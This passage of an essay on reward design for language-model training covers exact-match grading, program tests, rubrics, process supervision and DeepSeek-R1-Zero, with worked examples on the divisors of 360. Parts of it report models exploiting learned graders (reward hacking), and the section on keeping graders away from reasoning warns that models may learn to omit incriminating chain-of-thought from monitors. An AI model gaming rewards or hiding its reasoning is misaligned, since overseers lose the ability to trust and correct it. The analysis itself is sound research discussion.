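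The graded reward also contains more human knowledge than its name suggests. It gives partial credit for each part of the specification that the model proves. In the proof-only task, it also gives credit for establishing intermediate facts taken from the reference proof, which the model never sees. This credit hints at the solution, but it is fairly safe because any complete and honest proof scores at least 2 and a partial one at most 1, so a complete proof that differs from the expert's still scores higher than any partial proof. In the other task, the model had help from a second model trained on proofs. Without that help, it scored 88.7%.

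Expert solutions can also fail as training data because of how experts write. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former competition mathematicians to write detailed solutions to 50 problems, then trained a model to imitate them. The model solved only 5.5% of 256 competition problems on a single attempt. They had the writers revise the solutions three times, adding headings for false starts and simple special cases, but the scores after these revisions were only 3.9% to 5.0%. The same model solved 19.3% when trained on another model's long solutions to the same 50 problems.

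Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and often put the conclusion before the steps that support it. A worked solution is therefore an incomplete demonstration, since it records the finished argument but leaves out most of the search for it. Barto and Dietterich made the same point about handwriting, that people can do the task without being able to record everything they did.

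If models learn poorly from human solutions because the solutions skip steps, filling in the gaps should help. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses 417 competition problems that a small model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with human solutions. Training the model to copy these solutions made it worse. The researchers then showed the model each solution and had it write out the reasoning in its own words, including the steps the human had skipped. They trained it on these longer versions, with a penalty for jumping straight from one known result to the next.

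On 60 more recent problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. Reward training on the same 417 problems raised it only to 53.3%, which is unsurprising because the model hardly ever solved those problems. Training on the rewritten solutions slightly lowered the model's success rate on a single attempt, from 9.8% to 8.8%.

Mendes and colleagues also tried reward training on a more ordinary set of over 40,000 problems. It raised the share solved on a single attempt from 9.8% to 12.0%, but lowered the share solved within 128 attempts from 51.7% to 41.7%. This looks much like the result in AlphaGo, where reward training produced a stronger player with a narrower range of moves.

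Copying expert knowledge directly often does harm, but these experiments don't show that the knowledge is useless to a model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that solutions from stronger models could be better training material than human ones, even when all the models' final answers were wrong. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions also made them more useful, so style evidently explains some of the difference. *LeAct* (2026) starts from an expert program's unexplained actions, has a model write reasoning that would lead to each action, and trains on the reasoning that passes a filter. This worked better than copying the actions in the larger games it tested.

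Training a model to copy demonstrations sometimes works far better than training it on reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failed training runs. After learning from 1,200 correct demonstrations, a model scored 0.785 out of 1 on the harder problems. Fifteen steps of reward training on the original model left it at 0.314, almost exactly where it had started. Adding 60 steps of reward training after the demonstrations raised the score by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on less familiar ones.

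Fifteen steps is a very short trial of reward training. The problems also came from only 30 templates, or about 40 demonstrations per template if Sagtani and Garg spread them evenly. When demonstrations cover nearly everything a model will meet, it has little to discover. Rewards seem to help more when the test differs from the training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that models trained on outcome rewards coped with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained by imitation did not. Even the reward-trained models first needed some imitation training to answer in a stable format.

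Developers can combine rewards with demonstrations. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) trained models on rewards and on stronger models' solutions at the same time, which worked better than rewards alone or imitation followed by rewards. A demonstration can also serve as evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert reasoning this way to learn a reward. The model can find better approaches than the expert's if the learned reward is high for any sound reasoning, but a reward that only measures how closely the model's steps resemble the expert's still trains it to copy the expert.

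## Reference answers and the grading of steps

Developers can reward a model for agreeing with a stored reference, which may be a final number, a set of tests for a program, a short text, or a full worked solution. The model's freedom in solving the problem depends on how much of a solution the reference contains and how developers compare it with the response.

Three derivations for the question about 360 show how much this matters. The first is the familiar method that uses the exponents in 2³ × 3² × 5. The second lists the divisors in pairs, from 1 × 360 to 18 × 20, and counts 12 pairs, or 24 divisors. The third adds up the exponents to get 6, then multiplies by one more than the number of different primes, so 6 × 4 = 24. The third rule is wrong and works for 360 only by luck. For 12, which has 6 divisors, it gives 9.

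### Final numbers

When the reference answer is a stored final number, grading usually requires an exact match, so all three derivations score 1. Because the comparison ignores the method, a correct method that nobody foresaw would also score 1, but so does the derivation that uses the faulty rule.

Finding the answer in a response takes some care. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, and use a language model to extract values from its responses. They hide the stored answer from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of using the response. The extractor must return a value, such as a time or a number, and never its own verdict that the response is correct. A fixed program then compares that value with the stored answer.

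A guess is more likely to be right when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and exact-match grading will reward it each time. Yu and colleagues therefore rewrote many of their multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. In one of their three datasets, the share of multiple-choice questions fell from 31.8% to 8.8%.

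### Program tests

If the task is to write a program that counts divisors, the developers can run the program and check its output. A program that uses the faulty rule passes the tests on 360 and 7, because 7 has a single prime with an exponent of 1, and 1 × 2 = 2. A test on 12 catches the mistake. A program that lists factor pairs passes all three tests but may still have a bug, since it can count 6 twice in the pair 6 × 6 and find 10 divisors of 36 instead of 9. The developers need to test a square number to catch this bug.

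These tests don't check whether a program uses primes or pairs, so an unforeseen correct program would pass. But tests can still depend on an incidental detail of their author's own solution. If the task is to list the divisors of 360 and the stored output is in increasing order, a program that prints 1, 360, 2, 180 and so on will fail, even if nobody asked for an order. Comparing the outputs as sets would fix this. A time limit is harder to classify because it rejects some correct programs, but users may well care about speed.

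### Short texts

Suppose the question is why 360 has 24 divisors, and the reference answer explains that a divisor can contain up to three 2s, up to two 3s and at most one 5. A judge model then has to compare the response with the reference. In Yu and colleagues' system, the judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and may check, among other things, whether the response expresses the same meaning as the reference in different words.

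By that standard, the explanation from prime factors scores 1 but the one from pairs scores 0, or perhaps 0.5 from a lenient judge. If the developers instead ask the judge whether the explanation is correct, and provide the reference only as background, the explanation from pairs should also score 1. The reference is the same in both cases, so the judge's instructions determine whether it works as an objective or a solution.

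This problem is less serious for plain facts. If the stored text gives the month a company's financial year ends, every correct response has the same meaning.

### Worked solutions

Grading against a stored worked solution can cause the most harm. Suppose the solution has four steps: factor 360, add one to each exponent, multiply the results, and state that the answer is 24. A simple measure of similarity is the share of these steps that appear in the response. The derivation from pairs contains only the last step, so it scores 0.25. The faulty derivation contains the first and the last, so it scores 0.5.

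| What the developers compare | Prime factors | Pairs | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A program's output for 360 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A program's output for 360, 7 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The meaning of an explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The steps of a worked solution | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If these three responses formed a training group, the average similarity would be about 0.58. The response with pairs would be 0.33 below average and the faulty one 0.08 below, so training would discourage the correct but unusual method more strongly than the incorrect one.

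A finer measure wouldn't necessarily help. One common measure counts how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. If a response copies a 200-character worked solution but has one wrong character in the final answer, the similarity is still 0.995. Yu and colleagues noticed that responses with one mistake and responses with ten can both score above 0.9 on this measure.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

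DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is the clearest case of training on final answers without demonstrations. The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

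The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to putting the reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could check it. For programming problems, the team ran the code on prepared tests.

The format reward gives no advice about mathematics, but together with the prompt it encourages the model to reason before it answers, which is a slight hint. The team said they used it because marked-off reasoning is easier to interpret and study. By that account, it is a limit on how the model works that they wanted for its own sake.

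Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The team tracked the model's progress on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team took the most common answer from several attempts, the success rate reached 86.7%, well above that of the average human competitor.

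The model's responses also became much longer. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. The team didn't reward any of this directly. But they doubled the maximum response length after about 8,200 steps, and both the scores and the lengths jumped at that point, so the result depended partly on a human choice about the environment.

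R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team first trained the base model on several thousand examples of more conversational reasoning. That version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples. Reward training then raised it to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8% after more of both kinds of training.

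They also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the model perform slightly worse, but they kept it because people find such reasoning easier to read. Since they kept it knowing that it didn't help with the rest of the goal, it was a limit on which solutions were acceptable rather than a hint about how to find them.

For reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues did not use learned graders to judge either results or reasoning steps. They had observed that a model trained for long against such a grader finds ways to exploit it. Retraining the grader to stop this takes a lot of computation and complicates the rest of the training process. They did need a learned grader for general helpfulness, but used its preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*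 (2024) adds that this was feasible only after the earlier stages had given the model a solid basis in reasoning.

Guo and colleagues conclude that training depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computation, rather than on large amounts of human annotation. On the narrow reading of the bitter lesson, this is about as good as training can get, since the questions and checks specify no method. On the broad reading, much depends on where the next hard questions come from. Grading against stored answers also limits developers to questions that some person or program has already solved. This includes counting the divisors of 360, which a computer can do by trying every number, but it rules out open problems unless a program can check a solution without a stored answer.

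### New methods and old ones

R1-Zero learned without demonstrations only in the sense that nobody gave it examples to imitate after pretraining. Its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a lot of worked reasoning, and some answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web. They think learning from this text let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reward training could pick out the good ones.

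Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue that such training mostly teaches a model to pick out solutions the base model can already produce. They varied the number of attempts models had at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models solved more problems with one attempt or a few, but with a large number of attempts the base models caught up or overtook them.

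A small example shows how this can happen. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Mendes and colleagues saw the same pattern in their reward training on ordinary problems.

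One reply is that a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Someone who guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right AIME answer at least once in 1,000 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and they used a language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, they found that reward-trained models could stay ahead even with many attempts. This reply has some force, but it relies on the kind of judge model that the DeepSeek team distrusted.

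Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

The two sides are partly arguing about what "already in the base model" means. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in the strictest sense every solution is already there. AlphaGo Zero could likewise have played a perfect game by chance on its first day, but nobody concludes that it learned nothing new. Saying that a solution is already in the base model is informative only if the claim includes a number, such as success within 256 attempts.

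That number also matters for training. If a method appears once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of containing it, and the reward can't reinforce a method the model never tries. I think reward training probably mostly strengthens methods the model already uses occasionally, and reaches unfamiliar ones through a series of small changes, each of which has to raise the reward by itself. If so, a final-answer reward leaves the method open, but the text the model first trained on still strongly influences which methods it finds, unlike in AlphaGo Zero, which didn't start from human examples.

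### Grading the steps

A reward for final answers doesn't distinguish the faulty rule from the two sound derivations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers grade language models, uses the term "spurious reasoning" for a correct answer reached through flawed logic. The main reason for *process supervision*, which grades the steps of a solution as well as its result, is to detect such reasoning.

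*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both methods led to about the same number of correct answers, but training on final answers needed less labelling. The best systems lowered the share of wrong final answers from 16.8%, the previous best, to 12.7%. They also lowered the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, which required either labels on steps or a learned grader that imitated such labels.

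Grading steps worked better than grading final answers in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a grader on them. For each of 500 harder competition problems, the grader then chose one of up to 1,860 attempts by another model. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

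This experiment tested how well a grader selects from finished attempts, so the model that wrote them could not learn which answers the grader scored highly. Yu and colleagues point out that a flawed grader only adds noise when the responses are fixed, but training rewards the model for exploiting any consistent flaw. This difference probably explains why the 2023 results looked so promising, while the DeepSeek team kept learned step graders out of its reasoning reward two years later.

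Developers in 2026 have found some ways around this. Yu and colleagues reward a model for meeting several criteria per question, including reasoning steps and details of the image, and check as many as they can with fixed programs. A response that fails an essential criterion earns nothing, so a model can't make up for it with easier points elsewhere. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The gains are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding reasoning steps.

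Where a formal proof is possible, a program can check every step, so no learned grader is needed. Ma and colleagues' model, which wrote proofs about computer programs, had this advantage.

### Valid steps and expected steps

"Grading the steps" can mean either checking whether each step is *valid*, so that it follows from the question and the earlier steps, or checking whether it *matches* a step in a stored solution.

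The derivation of 24 that lists pairs passes the first check because every step is valid, and a correct method that nobody had thought of would pass too. The faulty rule fails because nothing justifies multiplying the sum of the exponents by 4. On the second check, which compares steps with a worked solution, the faulty rule scored higher than the list of pairs. Checking validity therefore corrects the main weakness of a final-answer reward without prescribing a method, whereas checking for expected steps builds in the solution.

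Ma and colleagues' graded reward combined the two checks, but it gave so little credit for expected facts that a valid proof by another route was not at a serious disadvantage.

A grader that judges validity can also favour some methods by accident. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying together the grader's probabilities that each step was correct. Suppose the grader gives every step a probability of 0.97. The four-step derivation from prime factors scores 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. If the derivation from pairs has 13 steps, one for each pair and one for the total, it scores about 0.67. Both are correct, but the longer one scores lower because more probabilities below 1 are multiplied together.

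Grading steps is also difficult when a model makes false starts. Guo and colleagues quote a response in which R1-Zero begins to solve an equation, stops, and re-evaluates the problem from the start. A grader that deducts marks for every invalid step will penalise a model that tries something, finds the mistake and recovers, even though people and programs usually find solutions by trying things. A developer can avoid this problem by grading only the steps of the final write-up.

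Valid steps are part of the objective for someone who asks for a proof. Someone who asks how many divisors 360 has needs only the number, and valid steps are a means of getting it reliably. In that case, requiring valid steps is a hint about how to solve the problem, but an unusually safe one, because every sound method uses valid steps.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Grading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, also poses a safety risk. Developers check this reasoning, either themselves or with another program, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out the incriminating parts.

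OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for training its most advanced models with reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

OpenAI hasn't always followed this guideline to keep graders away from the reasoning. It had earlier discovered that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought while some of its recent models were training. It analyzed the effects and found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed.

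In 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. They also applied a reward for using one language directly to the chain of thought. Under OpenAI's guideline, automated graders could not apply the harmlessness or language reward to the chain of thought.

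The guideline still allows process supervision. A developer can ask for a proof or a worked derivation as part of the answer and check whether each step is valid. The model can search for that proof or derivation in private, using pairs, prime factors or some method that nobody has thought of.

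## What an expert rubric specifies

Developers use rubrics to grade work such as advice to a patient or a memo to a client. A program can check every step of a formal proof, and a stored answer is enough to grade a count of divisors, but neither method helps much with this kind of work.

### From criteria to a reward

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations about health, or nearly ten per conversation and about 185 per physician. HealthBench is a test for comparing models, but developers can use similar criteria as a training reward. A later set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' professional queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on it because a response's length can influence an automated grader.

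For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists from Chinese hospitals wrote the rubric criteria and three other clinicians checked the evidence. Each criterion describes one thing that a response should or shouldn't do, and each medical claim needs a source. The weights depend on clinical importance and on how much harm a mistake could cause. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, started instead from one ideal answer to each case, drafted by a clinician, and broke it into 25 to 62 criteria. A rubric made from a single answer can easily specify how that answer reached its conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

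The judge model then marks the response against each criterion. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, the judge receives the clinical context, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false with a short reason. If its output is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet. Judges can be fairly accurate. Ismail and colleagues compared three judge models with experts on 552 verdicts and found 92.8% to 94.6% agreement.

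To combine the verdicts, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divide by the total weight:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the response, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Exact-match grading is the special case in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored reference answer, and the formula then gives the same reward of 1 or 0 as before.

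Some developers give a negative weight to things a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The paper also notes that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones. In Ismail and colleagues' five clinical cases, three leading models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the critical ones, so a simple sum could make a response look better than it is.

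Gunjal and colleagues also tried dropping the formula and giving the judge the whole list of criteria, each with its category, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This judge could in principle not penalize an unusual response for failing a criterion. This version did best overall, though its scores are harder to explain.

### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* is a paper from Scale AI, a training-data company, accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR for 2026. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o, not physicians, wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from a reference answer to each question. During training, Qwen wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

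In the simplest alternative, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher than this on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. (Scale AI's announcement of an earlier version put the HealthBench gain at 28%.) These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but useful, because that test isn't graded with a rubric, so a model can't do better on it just by learning to satisfy rubric graders. Using the same four general criteria for every question, such as that the response should be concise, did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

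A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| How the team trained the model | Score on the 1,000 test prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference answer | 32.0 |
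| Rubric by a model that had seen it | 35.9 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |

The best rubric beat the simple rating by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric already beat the simple rating by 7.8. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version "significantly surpasses" the comparison with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

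Expert guidance made more difference than that. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, the trained model scored 35.9 with reference answers to draw on and 32.4 without them. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers raised the score only to 34.2. The guidance also made judging more accurate. The team took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved, made a deliberately worse copy of each, and had judges of various sizes score both. Judges with a rubric scored the original higher more often than judges without one, and the difference was greatest for smaller judges. Rubrics written from reference answers worked better than those written without them.

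Small differences in these scores probably don't mean much, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in another. The physicians' rubrics and the models' rubrics are therefore roughly tied. In the second comparison, removing the category labels, which told the judge how important each criterion was, raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8. Keeping only the most important criteria lowered it to 34.9. This drop is a reason to be cautious about shortening rubrics, but the team removed criteria by importance, not by type. No experiment removed only the criteria that prescribe a method, so we can't tell from these results which type the model learned from.

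### Sorting the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues put each criterion in one of four categories. *Essential* criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, *important* ones cover key reasoning, completeness and clarity, *optional* ones cover helpful style or extra depth, and *pitfall* ones cover common mistakes. Pitfalls are the rarest, at 13.1% of the medical criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 items from other rubrics and found a similar imbalance, with about 90% rewarding a response for containing something.

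These categories rank criteria by importance, so an essential criterion can specify either an objective or a solution. One of the published medical rubrics has both. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity) by his weight and by 0.3, gets 780 units, and then says that standard practice is to start with only part of that, about 150. The descriptions below are shortened:

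| Criterion | Weight | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula with 0.3 | 5 | a method |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | a result |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | a result, since the reader might otherwise give the rest |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before adjusting the dose | 3 | a method |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | a sign of good work |
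| Notes that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | a sign of good work |
| Fails to mention the risks of giving the full amount | −1 | a missing result |

The two method criteria are worth 8 of the 22 positive points. A response that recommended the same dose for good reasons but never calculated the 780, which the reference answer sets aside, would score at most 14/22, or 0.64.

A sign of good work, unlike a method, is evidence that the writer understood the problem, and a sound response would usually show it whatever approach it took. For example, under the guide for rubric writers in *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, a rubric should require an explanation of *why* survivors are the main audience, not just a statement that they are. This makes it harder to earn the credit with a lucky guess. But excellent work can lack such a sign, as when a specialist writing a short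 note to another specialist leaves out what they both know.

Professionals also want some kinds of reasoning for their own sake. *PRBench* (2025), a set of criteria for finance and law, has a category for formulas, steps and references that let another professional review, reproduce or challenge the work. A bank would require these even if they made the figures no more accurate, because it must be able to defend the figures later. The requirement is therefore a limit on means and belongs to the objective, like the robot arm's smooth movement.

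One line in Gunjal and colleagues' instructions could belong to several of these types. If the reasoning should come before the answer, the instructions tell the model writing the rubric to add an important criterion that the response "presents the explanation before stating the final answer". A teacher might want this order so that pupils follow the argument. The order can also affect a language model's accuracy, because the model writes one token at a time and can use what it has already written. For a small model that doesn't reason privately first, the line is therefore a useful hint. For a model that has already worked out the answer in a private chain of thought, the line only affects layout, and a doctor in a hurry might well prefer to see the dose at the top. The hint became less useful as models improved, as Sutton would expect of built-in knowledge, though here the knowledge is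 in the reward.

Some rubric writers already try to keep methods out of their criteria. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs its rubric-writing model to describe an outcome or clinical goal in every criterion, never a process step. The exception is when a conclusion is debatable, in which case the criterion should check the reasoning instead. This exception is sensible because doctors who disagree about a treatment may still agree about whether somebody has argued for it properly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for making rubrics deliberately faulty, and one of the faults is demanding one exact method when the task permits many valid ones.

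Counting the criteria about reasoning doesn't show how common this fault is. Chemists, physicists, consultants and finance professionals wrote the criteria for *ProfBench* (2025), and 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning. Most of those check whether the logic is valid and correct, which a response can satisfy by any sound route.

### The court's argument

A tax case from West Virginia is harder to classify. Scale AI used a rubric designed for law to train a small model to analyse legal cases, with 51 cases for training and 41 for testing. Its example concerns RGIS, a company that counts stock for shops. RGIS employees enter what they see on the shelves into portable computers, and the company sends the shop a report. West Virginia exempts "electronic data processing services" from sales tax, and RGIS argued that the exemption covered its work.

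According to the rubric, the response should say that the court ruled against RGIS, apply the right section of the tax code, and explain that the "true object" of the service was counting stock, not processing data. Lawyers need a court's reasons as well as its decision to work out what will happen to the next company, so the last criterion describes something they need from the response, even though it can look like a demand for one particular argument.

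Whether a criterion that requires the court's argument is a method criterion depends on the task. If a client asks why the court decided as it did, any correct response must report that argument. If the client only wants to know who will win, the argument is a means of predicting the outcome. If RGIS asks its own lawyer for the strongest case it can make, requiring the court's argument penalises good work. RGIS's lawyers argued that the law exempted data processing whatever the customer ultimately used it for, and a lower court had ruled in the company's favour.

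A more basic problem is that the criterion doesn't match the court's reasons very well. In *RGIS Inventory Specialists v. Palmer*, Starcher (2001) reasoned for the state's highest court that cans on a shelf are not data until somebody records them. An employee who counts them is therefore creating data, and the exemption covers only the processing of data. Any electronic processing of the count after it is recorded is exempt. Starcher doesn't use the phrase "true object". The opinion does include the similar idea that one has to determine what the customer is buying, but the holding rests on the difference between creating data and processing it. The rubric also cites subsection (a)(7) of the tax code, whereas the court applied (a)(22).

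A response that described the opinion accurately could therefore lose credit on two criteria. (Scale presents these criteria as examples, so the ones it trained on may have been worded differently.) The difference could matter to a client. Suppose a company does a little counting and a lot of data processing. If only the "true object" of the service mattered, the whole bill might be untaxed, but on Starcher's reasoning the company would probably still owe tax on the counting. When a rubric grades reasoning, its writer has to get the reasoning right, which takes more expertise than recording who won.

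Scale reports that the small model's accuracy in identifying the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1, a much larger model without this training. These percentages correspond to 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, which suggests that two of the 41 test cases were left out of the scoring. If so, the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by one case. The result also can't show whether the "true object" criterion helped, because the rubric also rewarded a correct outcome.

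### Two explanations for a ten-year-old

The example of explaining to a ten-year-old why 360 has 24 divisors shows how method criteria affect a ranking. Suppose an expert writes five criteria for the explanation, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues' formula: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

The conventional response uses prime factors and their exponents. It is correct, but the child has never learned about exponents and soon gets lost. The child follows all of the unconventional response, which counts the different rectangles that 360 tiles can make. There are 12, from 1 × 360 to 18 × 20, and each has two different side lengths, so 360 has 24 divisors. The response also explains that there are no other rectangles, because increasing the first side past 18 only repeats the same ones with their sides swapped.

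| Criterion | Weight | Prime factors | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that there are 24 divisors | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| A ten-year-old could follow it | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Breaks 360 into prime factors | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Adds one to each exponent and multiplies | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Score with all five criteria** | 4.3 | **0.77** | **0.67** |
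| **Score without the two method criteria** | 2.9 | **0.66** | **1.00** |

With all five criteria, the conventional response scores 3.3/4.3 and the other scores 2.9/4.3, even though the person who asked would clearly prefer the other one. Training on these two responses as a group would make the prime factors response more likely and the rectangles response less likely. Without the method criteria, the rectangles response scores higher, by a much wider margin.

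The conventional response won because it gained 1.4 from the method criteria and lost only 1.0 by being too hard for the child. In general, if a conventional response earns method criteria with a total weight of $M$, while a better response earns none of them but gains $D$ more on everything else, the conventional one wins whenever

$$M > D$$

A single method criterion with a small weight is fairly harmless, but several together can outweigh an essential result.

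Bad mathematics still scores low without the method criteria. Suppose a third response uses the faulty rule that reaches 24 only by luck, and the child can't follow this response either. It breaks 360 into primes but fails the criterion about false statements, which is in both rubrics. It therefore scores 1.7/4.3, or 0.40, on the full rubric and 1.0/2.9, or 0.34, on the shorter one.

There are still reasons to keep the method criteria. They give partial credit to a weak model that factors 360 correctly and then makes a mistake. This credit is useful as reward shaping, though not of the safe kind, because the model keeps it at the end. Or the person who asked might be a teacher whose class is studying prime factors. In that case the two criteria are part of the result, although the teacher should have mentioned this in the request.

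Method criteria are also easier to mark. A judge model can easily check whether a response factors 360, but it can only estimate what a ten-year-old would understand. Gunjal and colleagues ask for criteria that non-expert readers can check without inferring anything. That helps make verdicts reliable, but it probably pushes rubric writers towards steps and formulas. Even so, an unreliable mark for what someone wants can be better than a reliable mark for one way of getting it. If the judge got the second criterion wrong 30% of the time, the rectangles would still average 0.90 on the shorter rubric, against 0.76 for the prime factors, whereas the full rubric would put the prime factors first even with a perfect judge.

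Medical schools have had similar trouble with the checklists they use to examine students. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research comparing two kinds of checklist for physical examinations. One listed everything a thorough student might do, while the other kept only the items that help distinguish competing diagnoses. The selective lists gave scores that generalised better. Their items are still steps the student has to perform, so this is evidence for leaving out unnecessary steps, but not for grading the diagnosis alone.

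### Values and strategies

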